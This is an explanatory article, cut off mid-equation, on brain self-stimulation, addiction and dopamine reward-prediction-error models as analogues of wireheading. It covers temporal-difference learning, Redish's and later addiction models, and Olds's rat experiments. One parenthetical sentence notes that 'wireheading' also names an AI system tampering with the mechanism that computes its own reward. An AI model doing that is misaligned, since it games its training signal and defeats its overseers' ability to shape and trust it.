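# Brain self-stimulation, addiction and hijacked reward as analogues of wireheading

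## Wireheading, reward signals and how brains learn from them

Wireheading means obtaining a reward signal directly while bypassing whatever the signal is there to track. The reward signal is the quantity, in a brain or in a training process, that strengthens the behaviour that came before it. In an animal, food, water or sex would normally set it off. An electrode in the right part of the brain sets it off with none of these present, as rats showed in the 1950s when they learned to press a lever for current. Drugs act on the same parts of the brain chemically, and gambling reaches them through the eyes and ears, so drug users and gamblers are the nearest thing to wireheads outside a laboratory. (Engineers also use the word for an AI system that tampers with the mechanism computing its own reward.)

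Most people who could get reward directly don't seek it that way, but some do so for years, despite great harm to themselves. An explanation of how brains learn from reward has to cover both groups. The simplest theory of learning doesn't, because it implies that anyone who comes across a direct source of reward should return to it more and more.

### Where the word comes from

The American science-fiction writer Larry Niven did much to make the idea famous. In his novella published in the magazine *Galaxy* in January 1969, a detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, grinning. The man had starved over several weeks while an implant fed current to the pleasure centres of his brain, as SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) recounts. People in the story's twenty-second century know that the implant is addictive, and they hold "current" addicts responsible for what happens to them.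 The detective still suspects foul play because he cannot believe that his friend would choose to die like that.

Niven called the story "The Organleggers". It became "Death by Ecstasy" in a collection later that year, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* entry. The word "wirehead" may not come from this story, though people often date it to the story too. In the Straight Dope message board thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who skimmed the text found only the term "current addiction", but found "wirehead" in a 1973 Niven story. Another reader credits the device, though not the word, to a 1959 story by Cordwainer Smith. Forum posts are weak evidence, but these claims can be checked against the books.

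The term "wireheading" has since gained a wider sense on the discussion site LessWrong, where it also covers any method that produces "counterfeit utility" by directly maximising a good feeling. This sense is based on the feeling rather than on the reward signal used in the definition above. The difference matters because, as LessWrong notes, there is some evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct.

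### Learning from a number

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can improve by trial and error when its only feedback is a number. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their textbook, describe a learner that senses the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Nobody tells it which action is right. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and its only objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Because the best course of action may include steps that bring no reward, most such learners also estimate each state's value, which is the total reward they can expect from there onwards. Standing in a queue for lunch, for example, has low reward and high value. Sutton and Barto call rewards "analogous" to pleasure and pain, and make no stronger claim about feeling.

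The learner improves its estimates by checking each one against the next. This method, temporal-difference learning, takes two lines:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

$V(s)$ is the value of the state the learner has just left, $V(s')$ is the value of the state it has reached, and $r$ is the reward it received on the way. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward prediction error $\delta$ is what the learner got, plus what it now expects, minus what it had expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one error shifts the estimate. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this form of the update, for state values. The version in *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024) scores each action in each state, so that the learner can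 derive a policy directly from the scores.

Suppose a tone always comes before a squirt of juice worth 10, nothing of value follows the juice, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. At first the animal expects nothing from the tone, so the tone's value is 0. When the juice arrives, $\delta = 10 + 0 - 0 = 10$, and the tone's value rises to 5. On the next trial $\delta$ is only 5, and the value rises to 7.5. It then rises to 8.75 and keeps approaching 10, where the error is 0 and learning stops. If the juice then doesn't come, $\delta = 0 - 10 = -10$ and the value drops.

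Suppose a light now comes before the tone, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. When the tone follows the light there is no juice yet, but $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, so the light starts to gain value too. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains the intuition that if value suddenly jumps, the earlier states were undervalued, to the extent that the jump was predictable. Value therefore spreads backwards from a reward to the earliest reliable sign of it.

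The same trick lets a learner revise before the outcome is in. In the example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a driver expects a 30-minute trip and after 10 minutes sees that 35 remain. The estimate is now 45 minutes, and the driver can correct it by 15 without waiting to arrive. (Counted as reward, a longer trip is bad news, so the error is negative.)

In the two equations, $r$ is a number, and the learner updates on it in the same way whether juice or a wire produced it. Such a learner should return to a wire once it finds one. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on why organisms rarely fake their own rewards, adds that without boredom or diminishing returns, the learner might continue until it died of exhaustion or thirst.

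However, a learner that works purely by trial and error (model-free learning) gives brain stimulation through an electrode no value until it has tried it. Most people have never had an electrode in their brain, and on this account that would be enough to explain why they don't seek one. But people also plan, using a model of the world (model-based learning), and can work out from what they have heard roughly what heroin would do. If they still decline such rewards, inexperience doesn't explain why, and the reason probably lies in the goals they are planning for.

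### The reward circuit and dopamine

In mammals, the system that comes closest to computing $\delta$ is a set of connected brain regions built around dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. The most relevant dopamine cells lie in the ventral tegmental area, a small part of the midbrain. They send fibres to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the front half of the brain, and to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on reinforcement in autism therapy, describes this wiring as the main basis of reinforcement. The nucleus accumbens helps turn rewards, and cues for rewards, into action. The orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eye sockets, evaluates options and predicts their outcomes. The medial forebrain bundle is a cable of nerve fibres that passes through the hypothalamus and links the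 midbrain with the accumbens. It is the most studied site in intracranial self-stimulation, a procedure in which an animal or person acts to deliver current or light to its own brain.

Researchers connected the equation to dopamine cells in the 1990s. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes recordings from the midbrains of macaques that Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported on in 1997. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine cells fired more when a reward, or a cue for one, came unexpectedly. They did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to appear. These three responses correspond to the 10, 0 and −10 in the juice example.

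This resemblance does not prove that dopamine cells cause learning. The causal test used blocking, an effect Leon Kamin described in rats in the late 1960s. Once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns almost nothing about a second cue presented with the first, because the outcome is already expected and there is no error to learn from. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues ran a blocking experiment in which they activated rats' dopamine cells with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen nerve cells respond to light, and the rats did learn about the second cue. The result bears directly on wireheading because the experimenters supplied the training signal themselves and the rats learned from it. The experiment did not test whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation.

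Dudhabhate and Costa list several later findings that fit the theory less neatly. Dopamine in the accumbens ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The plain equation does not allow this, although a modest change to the model can accommodate it. Some dopamine cells respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. The finding hardest to reconcile with the theory is that dopamine also supports learning when there is no reward at all. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either greatly improve the framework or drop it, while *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* concludes that the newer work complicates the picture without overturning it. On either view, "the reward signal" is a simplification when applied to a brain. Current that excites dopamine cells may teach an animal several things at once, not only that what just happened was good.

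### Wanting, liking and goals

Wanting is the motivation to get a reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. They usually occur together, but laboratory work on drugs indicates that one can change without the other. The number of times an animal presses a lever and the amount a person spends are both measures of wanting, though they are easily mistaken for measures of liking.

Arguments about wireheading often run together the signal that trains a brain, the pleasure a person feels and the goals a person holds. Goals are the things a person plans for, and many of them concern the world and not the person's own state. Tomasik writes the goals of a parent of two as a weighted sum:

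$$\text{utility} = 1 \times \text{my happiness} + 0.5 \times \text{first child's happiness} + 0.5 \times \text{second child's happiness}$$

There can be more terms, for a spouse, friends, justice or art. The weights are only illustrative. Whatever their values, a wire in the parent's head can raise only the first term.

An electrode activates the brain's training signal directly, bypassing the senses. The position of its tip determines whether the stimulation also brings pleasure. The stimulation advances none of the person's other goals and may displace them.

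Addictive drugs chemically raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, so they too trigger the training signal without anything useful having happened. They often bring pleasure as well, at least early on. But goals play a larger role in drug use than in the stereotype of the blissful wirehead. People take drugs to dull pain, stay awake or fit in with friends, and sometimes the drug does what they intended.

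A slot machine's lights, sounds and payouts reach the brain through the eyes and ears, bypassing nothing, and the training signal responds as it would to any uncertain prize. The slot machine differs from the juice in its schedule of payouts. If one spin in ten pays 10, the value of a spin settles near 1, but each win still yields an error of about +9 and each loss an error of about −1, so the surprise never wears off. Gamblers may get some pleasure from this, but those who aim to come out ahead will, on average and over time, fail.

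The case philosophers discuss is a simulated life, after Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment. In Tomasik's variant, the machine makes its users believe that they, their families and the world are all perfectly happy. It would supply both the pleasure and, through false beliefs and sensations, the training signal. Users' goals about the world would go unmet without their ever finding out. According to Tomasik, people refuse to plug in because they judge the machine by the beliefs and values they hold beforehand, even though the beliefs they would hold afterwards would give them nothing to complain about.

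That is one possible explanation of why most people do not seek reward directly, though Tomasik calls the argument speculative. It applies to people who refuse in advance, with time to think. It explains much less about people who have already had the drug many times, because by then the training signal has changed what they are drawn to, and they can sincerely want to quit while still feeling a strong pull to go on. Explaining why people decline direct reward beforehand therefore requires separate evidence from explaining what happens to people who have had a lot of it.

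### The kinds of evidence

- Computational models work out what a brain would do if it learned by a given rule. They are exact about mechanism, but a model can match behaviour for the wrong reasons, and rival models often match it just as well.
- Animal experiments offer the tightest control, with real electrodes and real drugs. The animal has usually lived in a bare cage with little else to do, and it cannot report what it feels.
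- Laboratory studies of drugs in people can set measurements of the brain beside reports of wanting and liking. They tend to last hours or days, while addiction takes far longer.
- Case reports of patients with electrodes in reward regions are the closest thing to direct evidence on human wireheading. There are few of them, the patients were ill to begin with, and doctors write up the cases that strike them.
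- Population surveys reach people who never see a clinic, including those who tried a drug and stopped. They rely on memory and candour, and they miss many people who are dead, homeless or in prison.
- Choice experiments and treatment trials put a real alternative, such as money, in front of a drug user. What people do on an experimenter's terms may not last once the terms end.
- Field studies observe behaviour in daily life, including precommitment, which means acting now to restrict or penalise one's own later choices. People who volunteer to tie their own hands are unlikely to be typical.
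- Hypothetical choices put the question about the experience machine to people outright. An answer costs nothing to give, and some respondents may not accept the premise that the machine works.
- Experiments on AI systems let researchers change the reward at will and run the same test thousands of times. They are a poor guide to pleasure, since nobody knows whether the systems feel any, and a result from one model may not hold for the next.

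## Computational models of addiction

People who keep using an addictive drug often give up more and more for it. The prediction-error equation would not produce this pattern if the drug were only a large reward, because learning would stop once the drug's learned value matched the reward, and further doses would not raise it. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish showed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* that adding one term to the equation is enough to produce this worsening.

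### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the dose. Redish assumed that dopamine carries the prediction error. On that assumption, cocaine adds a piece of error that no expectation can subtract. When the learner leaves state $S_k$ and enters state $S_l$, where it gets the drug, the error becomes

$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^{d}[R(S_l) + V(S_l)] - V(S_k) + D(S_l),\; D(S_l)\}$$

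$R$ is the ordinary reward and $V$ the value of a state. The learner spent time $d$ in $S_k$, so $\gamma^d$ discounts for the delay. $D$ is the dopamine surge from the drug. Because of the "max", the error can never fall below $D$.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and $D$ is 0.2. The drug and a natural reward are each worth 1, arrive without delay and are followed by nothing of value. On the first trial the natural reward gives an error of 1 and the drug an error of 1.2, so their values rise to 0.10 and 0.12. The natural reward's value then keeps rising towards 1, while the drug's value passes 1 on the eighteenth trial. From then on the ordinary part of the drug's error is negative, so the max rule replaces it with zero and every dose raises the drug's value by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

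| Trials | Value of natural reward | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 20.66 |

Without the max rule, the drug's value would settle at 1.2, because expectation would eventually cancel the surge too.

Redish's simulated learner picks options in proportion to their values, so its choices depend on its history. When the drug in the table competes with a reward worth 3, the learner takes the drug 47 per cent of the time after 100 doses and 87 per cent after 1,000. A large enough alternative can still draw it away, but the size required keeps growing as the doses accumulate. Redish concluded that paying people to abstain should work best early on.

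In Redish's model, demand for a drug also becomes more inelastic, or less responsive to price, with use, while demand for food does not. A cost of 1 is 38 per cent of the drug's value after 100 doses and 5 per cent after 1,000. Redish contrasted this with the economists' theory of rational addiction, which on Redish's reading predicts that drug use responds to price about as much as other consumption does.

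Redish calls it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value really grows without limit, since the body adapts, and suggests multiplying both $R$ and $D$ by a factor that shrinks by 1 per cent with each dose. With the numbers above, all of a user's surges together could then add at most about 2 to the drug's value. Redish reports that simulations with this factor behaved much as before.

### The blocking tests

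The riskiest prediction of Redish's model was that cocaine should prevent blocking, the failure to learn about a new cue when an old one already predicts the reward. Blocking depends on the prediction error being zero. In the model, cocaine keeps the error at $D$ or above, so the new cue should still gain value.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, ran this experiment with rats that gave themselves cocaine. One group first took the drug with a tone, and the other took it with no signal. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together, and the experimenters measured how well the light alone worked as a reward. According to Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, the light became rewarding only for the rats that had not heard the tone earlier. Cocaine therefore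 did show blocking, contrary to the prediction of Redish's model, even though Redish had cocaine in mind when building it.

Nicotine might differ from cocaine. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) pointed out that cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and tends to quiet dopamine cells, whereas nicotine makes those cells fire in bursts, as an unexpected reward does. They gave 134 rats either food pellets or infusions of nicotine. A first cue predicted the reward for only half of each group. They then added a second cue that always came with the reward. Later, they offered the rats two levers, one of which switched on the second cue, and recorded the share of presses on that lever. A rat that had learned nothing about the second cue would score 0.50.

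With food, rats that already had a good predictor scored 0.59 and the others 0.69, which is blocking. With nicotine, the scores were 0.57 and 0.55, with no sign of blocking. Jaffe and colleagues took this as support for Redish, but the evidence is weak. The difference between food and nicotine was not significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.08). More seriously, neither nicotine group had reliably learned about the second cue, and an experiment can't show that a first cue failed to block learning if there was little learning to block. The remaining evidence comes from the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. Their average fell from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second. This drop was not statistically significant, but in so small a group that doesn't show there was no drop.

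The optogenetic blocking experiment described earlier is a cleaner test because it triggers the dopamine surge directly, without drugs. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, trained rats for about two weeks to expect sugar water during a sound, then added a flashing light for four days. In some rats, they activated dopamine cells with laser pulses as the sugar arrived. One comparison group received the same pulses between trials. Another received them as the sugar arrived but lacked the gene that makes the cells respond to the laser.

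The next day the experimenters presented the flashing light alone. On the first trial, rats that had received well-timed stimulation spent more time at the sugar port than either comparison group. The effect faded quickly, perhaps because no sugar came, and was only borderline when averaged over three trials (p = 0.055). In a separate experiment, the team stopped delivering sugar. Rats that got stimulation in its place kept going to the port more than the others did, even a day later with the laser off, but less than they had before the sugar stopped.

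The three blocking experiments are compatible if the flaw in Redish's model is its assumption about cocaine. Dopamine seems to rise even when a rat fully expects the cocaine it receives. Redish cites recordings in the nucleus accumbens that show one rise at the cue and another at the drug. *Disordered gambling*, a 2014 review, accepts this animal evidence but describes tests in people as more equivocal. But a slow rise in dopamine may not drive learning the way a brief burst of firing does. The laser pulses produce something much closer to $D$, so the model may describe stimulation through a wire in the brain better than it describes cocaine.

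Steinberg and colleagues also paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water, and the rats went on liking the two equally. They took this to mean that the pulses acted as an error signal and did not make the sugar a better reward. But a learner whose values kept growing might be expected to prefer the paired flavour. None of these experiments stimulated a rat for long enough to test whether value keeps rising.

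### Moving the baseline

Dezfouli and colleagues keep the surge but let the brain adjust to it. Their learner measures every reward against a baseline $\rho$:

$$\delta = \max\{r + V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\} - \rho, \qquad \rho = \bar{R} + \kappa$$

$\bar{R}$ is the learner's recent average reward. A run of large surges raises it until $\bar{R}$ cancels $D$ and the drug's value stops growing. $\kappa$ represents lasting damage. It rises a little with each dose and falls a little with each natural reward. With the published settings, $\kappa$ would take about 2,300 natural rewards to halve.

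Once the baseline has caught up with the surge, an expected dose produces almost no prediction error, so the model shows blocking. The model also corrects a shortcoming of Redish's version, in which a heavy user would still learn normally about food or money. The raised baseline is subtracted from every reward, so ordinary rewards lose value. It also increases the penalty for waiting, which makes the simulated user more likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later.

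In another simulation, a severe shock comes before the reward. The shock keeps the learner away from sugar however much it has had. It also keeps the learner away from cocaine early on, but not after long use. Experimenters had reported much the same pattern in rats in 2004.

Because the model retains the max rule, a shock that comes after the dose has no effect on the error. The learner should therefore press for the drug even after brief experience, however bad the shock. Dezfouli and colleagues call this prediction questionable and suggest replacing the max with an averaging rule, or adding a separate brain pathway for bad outcomes.

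Negative feedback may matter more in addiction than any of these equations allow for. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states* (2018) fitted a model with separate learning rates for wins and losses to the choices animals made after a dose of cocaine or amphetamine. The drugs sharply lowered the learning rate for losses but did not change the rate for wins. In *Withdrawal from escalated cocaine self-administration impairs reversal learning*, Zhukovsky, Puaud and colleagues (2019) found that the effects of negative feedback were also disrupted in rats that had stopped taking cocaine.

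Learning less from losses than from wins is a different and milder route to overvaluing something. If a bet pays 10 one time in ten, it is worth 1 on average, but a learner that updates half as strongly on losses as on wins will value it at about 1.8. The inflated value stays at that level, and the learner needs no surge to reach it.

### Reward as a return to balance

All these models take the size of a reward as given. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives it from the state of the body. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, defines reward as an outcome's approximate ability to restore the body's internal balance. The body has a setpoint $h^*$ for a quantity such as temperature or blood sugar, and "drive" measures how far the current level $h_t$ is from it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory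 Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives the reward from an outcome of size $K_t$ as the fall in drive:

$$r = \text{drive}(h_t) - \text{drive}(h_t + K_t)$$

Suppose an animal's setpoint is 10, its drive is the squared distance from that setpoint, and a snack raises its level by 2. The snack's reward is the reduction in drive. An animal at 4 gets a reward of 36 − 16 = 20, and an animal at 8 gets 4 − 0 = 4. A full animal, at 10, gets 0 − 4 = −4, so it finds the same snack unpleasant.

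*Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) applies this to drugs. Cocaine is rewarding because it corrects an internal shortfall very fast, and heavy use slowly raises the setpoint. If the setpoint in the example rises from 10 to 14, a dose that adds 2 at level 8 is worth 20 instead of 4. The user takes more just to get back to balance, and the setpoint rises further. The paper's simulations reproduce escalating use and the craving that a single dose sets off after a break. New experiments on rats also confirmed some predictions specific to the theory. Animals also pace their doses, which Redish's model leaves out. This pacing makes sense if a dose taken at the setpoint has negative value.

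The theory also makes unusually clear what wireheading bypasses. Reward depends on how far an internal quantity is from a setpoint that keeps the animal alive, and a drug can move either one without benefiting the animal.

### Habit, planning and other points of failure

Another family of models concerns which brain system, planning or habit, controls behavior. Planning uses a model of the world, while habit uses a stored value that the learner doesn't recompute when circumstances change. To tell them apart, experimenters spoil the reward, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then see whether the animal stops pressing the lever at once, which indicates planning, or continues for a while, which indicates habit. According to the habit account, repeated drug use shifts control from planning to habit, so the user keeps seeking a drug he no longer has any reason to want.

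The evidence for that shift to habit is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure on Adaptive Decision-Making* (2016), rats could press two levers for rewards, and the experimenters then made one lever's reward available for free. Rats with a history of cocaine exposure eventually pressed that lever less, though the reduction took ten sessions to appear. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021) say in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* that studies in people have not convincingly shown that habit takes over.

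Shimomura and colleagues propose a form of learning between habit and planning. Their learner stores, for each situation, a summary of where it usually leads. After the learner has pursued one goal for years, the summary becomes organised around that goal and stops updating. In their simulations, this alone can leave a persistent positive prediction error, without any chemical effect on dopamine.

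The 2014 gambling review raises an objection to Redish's model. If addiction requires a surge from outside the learning system, drugs should be able to cause it but gambling should not. A stimulating electrode would also supply such a surge. The model of Shimomura and colleagues, by contrast, applies to drinking, smoking and gambling.

Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) broadened Redish's 2004 model by treating addiction as the malfunction of a decision-making system that can fail in many separate ways. A drug can shift a setpoint or inflate a stored value. A person can also plan badly, discount the future too steeply or misread their situation, as when a gambler mistakes a lucky evening for skill. The ever-growing value in the 2004 model is only one of these faults. The broader account is probably closer to the truth, but it is also much harder to refute, because a failed prediction about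 one fault doesn't rule out the others.

### Price, relapse and who becomes addicted

The models make broadly similar predictions about how users respond to price, but differ in the details. Redish predicts that demand becomes steadily less elastic. Dezfouli and colleagues predict that users similarly become less sensitive to punishment, but only until the baseline has caught up. In the homeostatic model, a user whose setpoint has moved should pay more for the same dose, but less for another soon afterward. Habit models imply that a habitual user should ignore a price rise at first and respond after paying it a few times, while a planner would respond on hearing of it. Evidence that heavy users are generally not very sensitive to price therefore does little to distinguish the theories.

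Rats' choices are harder to explain with Redish's model. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) reports that the large majority of rats value cocaine less than sweetened water. The model allows for this early on, since a large alternative reward can outweigh the drug, but it also implies that the preference for sweetened water should weaken with every dose of cocaine.

Several of the models cannot fully explain relapse. In the basic equation, a value changes only when the learner meets the situation again. Someone who spends a year away from every reminder of the drug should therefore keep the old value and be likely to relapse on returning home. If the person instead meets the reminders repeatedly without getting the drug, the value should disappear permanently. Yet real animals often resume drug seeking after such unlearning. Redish acknowledged the problem in 2004, and Dezfouli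 and colleagues concede that their model shares it. Both suggest the same solution, a learner that treats the absence of the drug as a new situation instead of overwriting what it learned about the old one. The old value then returns when something suggests that the old situation is back.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) explains how relapse can occur without relearning. In the model, how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on both what the animal has learned and the state of its brain when it meets the cue. A change in that state can immediately make a familiar cue more attractive, with no new experience of the reward.

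Individual differences are the hardest test for these models, because most people who try a drug don't become addicted to it. Redish left variation between people out of the 2004 model, so its equation, taken literally, implies that people differ only in how many doses they have had. Dezfouli and colleagues can produce a learner that never becomes compulsive by making its surge and its reward small enough. They admit, however, that their model doesn't reproduce the finding that only some rats resist punishment after long use. Keramati and colleagues report that their model accounts for differences in how animals respond to dose. The 2008 framework allows for variation, since two people may have different faults and need different treatment. None of these models predicts which person will become addicted.

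### Enough to cause addiction, or the actual cause

The central idea of the 2004 paper remains in use despite its failed prediction. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) still calls a persistently positive prediction error "a leading hypothesis" for why drug cues trigger craving, in a version where the response of dopamine cells approaches a maximum. *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, a critique from December 2025, suggests that models of this type, which present addiction as a compulsion caused by faulty dopamine errors, may not fit the experience of people with addiction. It also notes that finding the right treatment for a person still often takes trial and error. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, concedes that addiction remains hard to define, so it is somewhat unclear what a successful model should reproduce.

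A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behavior. Redish showed that if expectation could never cancel a drug's dopamine surge, drug use would increase and become less sensitive to punishment, even if the drug's chemical effect stayed the same over time. This wasn't obvious beforehand. But Dezfouli and colleagues obtained the same growing indifference to punishment from a surge that the brain does eventually cancel, provided the drug's reward is large. Because the simulated users in both models keep pressing the lever despite shocks, this behavior can't be used to tell which model is correct. Finding a case where the models make different predictions took an experiment with rats, using a tone and a light.

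## Animal experiments on brain self-stimulation

The models in the previous section add a surge of dopamine to an ordinary learning rule. In intracranial self-stimulation, an animal can give itself something close to that surge without drugs, food, drink or any other external reward. Researchers have studied this behavior since 1953.

### A misplaced electrode

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner were working at McGill University in Montreal. Milner and a fellow student theorized that exciting the reticular formation, a brainstem network that controls arousal, would make an animal repeat whatever it had just done. Shizgal, in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, recounts that the tests were disappointing because rats tended to avoid the parts of a maze where they had received the current. One rat that Olds had prepared kept returning to the place where it had been stimulated. Its electrode had missed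 the reticular formation and ended up near the base of the forebrain. When the experimenters moved the rewarded spot, the rat began searching the new location, and Olds then trained it to press a lever for the current. Olds and Milner published the finding in 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed. Each press on a pedal gave the rat at most half a second of current, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. Without current, rats still pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, and then five times an hour or less, so 200 presses an hour was a clear sign of reward.

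Olds tried to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes. At 36 of the sites rats stimulated themselves repeatedly, at 11 they avoided the current, and at the other 29 they did neither. Pressing rates varied enormously with position:

| Site of electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Floor of the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
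| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Tomasik's worry about a learner with no diminishing returns therefore applies to some electrode positions but not others.

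To measure how badly rats wanted brain stimulation, Olds put a pedal at each end of a box with an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one end, then had to cross the grid for three more. Well-fed rats tolerated much stronger shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for a meal.

Rats in a maze remembered the current overnight and ran to get it. Their average time on each day's first run, before they had received any current, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. Olds had considered whether pressing was just a compulsion that took hold in a cramped box, and the maze results showed that it was not.

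Even so, much of the drive to self-stimulate seems to come from recent stimulation. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes an experiment in which thirsty rats could run to either water or brain stimulation. The rats chose stimulation if they had received free pulses moments earlier, but chose water after a long delay. Rats also tend to stop pressing the lever soon after the experimenter disconnects it.

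Not every animal sought self-stimulation. Masserman's group implanted electrodes in 8 rhesus monkeys and 6 cats, in the medial forebrain bundle and several other areas. *Brain Stimulation, Experience, and Behavior* reports that the animals variously ignored, avoided or sought the stimulation, and that all the cats ignored it. An animal's earlier preferences influenced its response, but electrode position made no significant difference. That contradicts Olds, though with only 14 animals spread over so many sites, the study could easily have missed an effect of position. The group also trained the animals to notice the weakest current they could detect. If the self-stimulation tests used current that weak, it may not have been strong enough to be rewarding. (Olds's rats usually pressed only at chance rates until the current reached 20 or 30 microamperes.) Still, rats that press tirelessly may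 not be typical of mammals, or even of rats with electrodes in other places.

### The rats that starved

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965), rats could eat for only one hour a day, the same hour in which they could press a lever for brain stimulation. Shizgal recounts that rats offered strong stimulation pressed the lever instead of eating and starved. This experiment is the usual source for the most famous claim about self-stimulation, that a rat will starve at the lever with food beside it. Popular versions of the claim leave out the time limit and describe the food as always available.

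The position of the electrode may be part of the reason. The lateral hypothalamus, the outer part of the hypothalamus, helps control eating, so current there may change a rat's hunger as well as compete with it. Olds found that stimulating the more lateral sites made rats eat more, and that these sites usually gave extremely high pressing rates. Nearer the midline, where current sometimes reduced eating, rats pressed much more slowly. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats*, Margules and Olds (1962) reported that every rat that ate when they switched on the current also stimulated itself at a high rate. Depriving the rats of food often raised that rate considerably. Growing hunger may therefore draw a rat with an electrode in this region to the lever as well as to food.

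The current may imitate food. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found cells in the lateral hypothalamus of monkeys that responded to food when the monkeys were hungry and stopped responding when they were full. The monkeys also stimulated themselves in this region, and did so less when full. A starving rat at the lever may be repeatedly getting the signal of a meal without eating, so no food builds up in its stomach to make it stop. Shizgal reports that food in the gut reduces the reward value of sugar much more than that of the stimulation.

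Other drives matter at other sites. Olds castrated a rat that had an electrode in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the forebrain. When its testosterone level was high, the rat worked for stimulation at 15 microamperes, but when the level was low, it ignored even 55. This was only one rat, but the result held over several cycles of the hormone. So even a reward that bypasses the senses can depend on the state of the body, which is consistent with the homeostatic models.

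The feeding sites are harder to explain with those models. The models define reward as a fall in drive, yet rats work for current that makes them eat more, which looks like a rise in drive. Olds suggested that the electric field might reach neighbouring hunger cells and reward cells at the same time.

Routtenberg and Lindy's experiment shows that a rat may choose the current even when it badly needs food and has little time to eat. Because they restricted food, the experiment leaves open whether a rat with constant access to food would starve.

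### What the current is worth

Presses per hour are a poor measure of how much a rat values stimulation. A rat can press only so fast, and a drug that makes it clumsy will slow it down even if the reward is unchanged. Researchers therefore turned to rate-frequency curves, varying the number of electrical pulses per second and recording the pressing rate at each frequency. The curve is S-shaped, low for weak stimulation and flat at the top for strong stimulation. If a drug lets a rat reach the same rate with 40 pulses per second instead of 50, the curve moves left, and researchers took this to mean that each pulse had become more rewarding.

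However, adding weight to the lever also moves the curve sideways, although it changes the cost of the reward and not its strength. Peter Shizgal's group dealt with this by varying both. In their experiments the rat has to hold the lever down for a set total time, the price, to earn a burst of stimulation. Time spent holding the lever counts as work, and everything else (grooming, resting, exploring) counts as leisure. Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013), in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, give the basic equation for the share of time $T$ that the rat spends working, which can be written in two parts:

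$$R = \frac{F^{g}}{F^{g} + F_{hm}^{g}}$$

$$T = T_{min} + (T_{max} - T_{min})\,\frac{R^{a}}{R^{a} + (P/P_e)^{a}}$$

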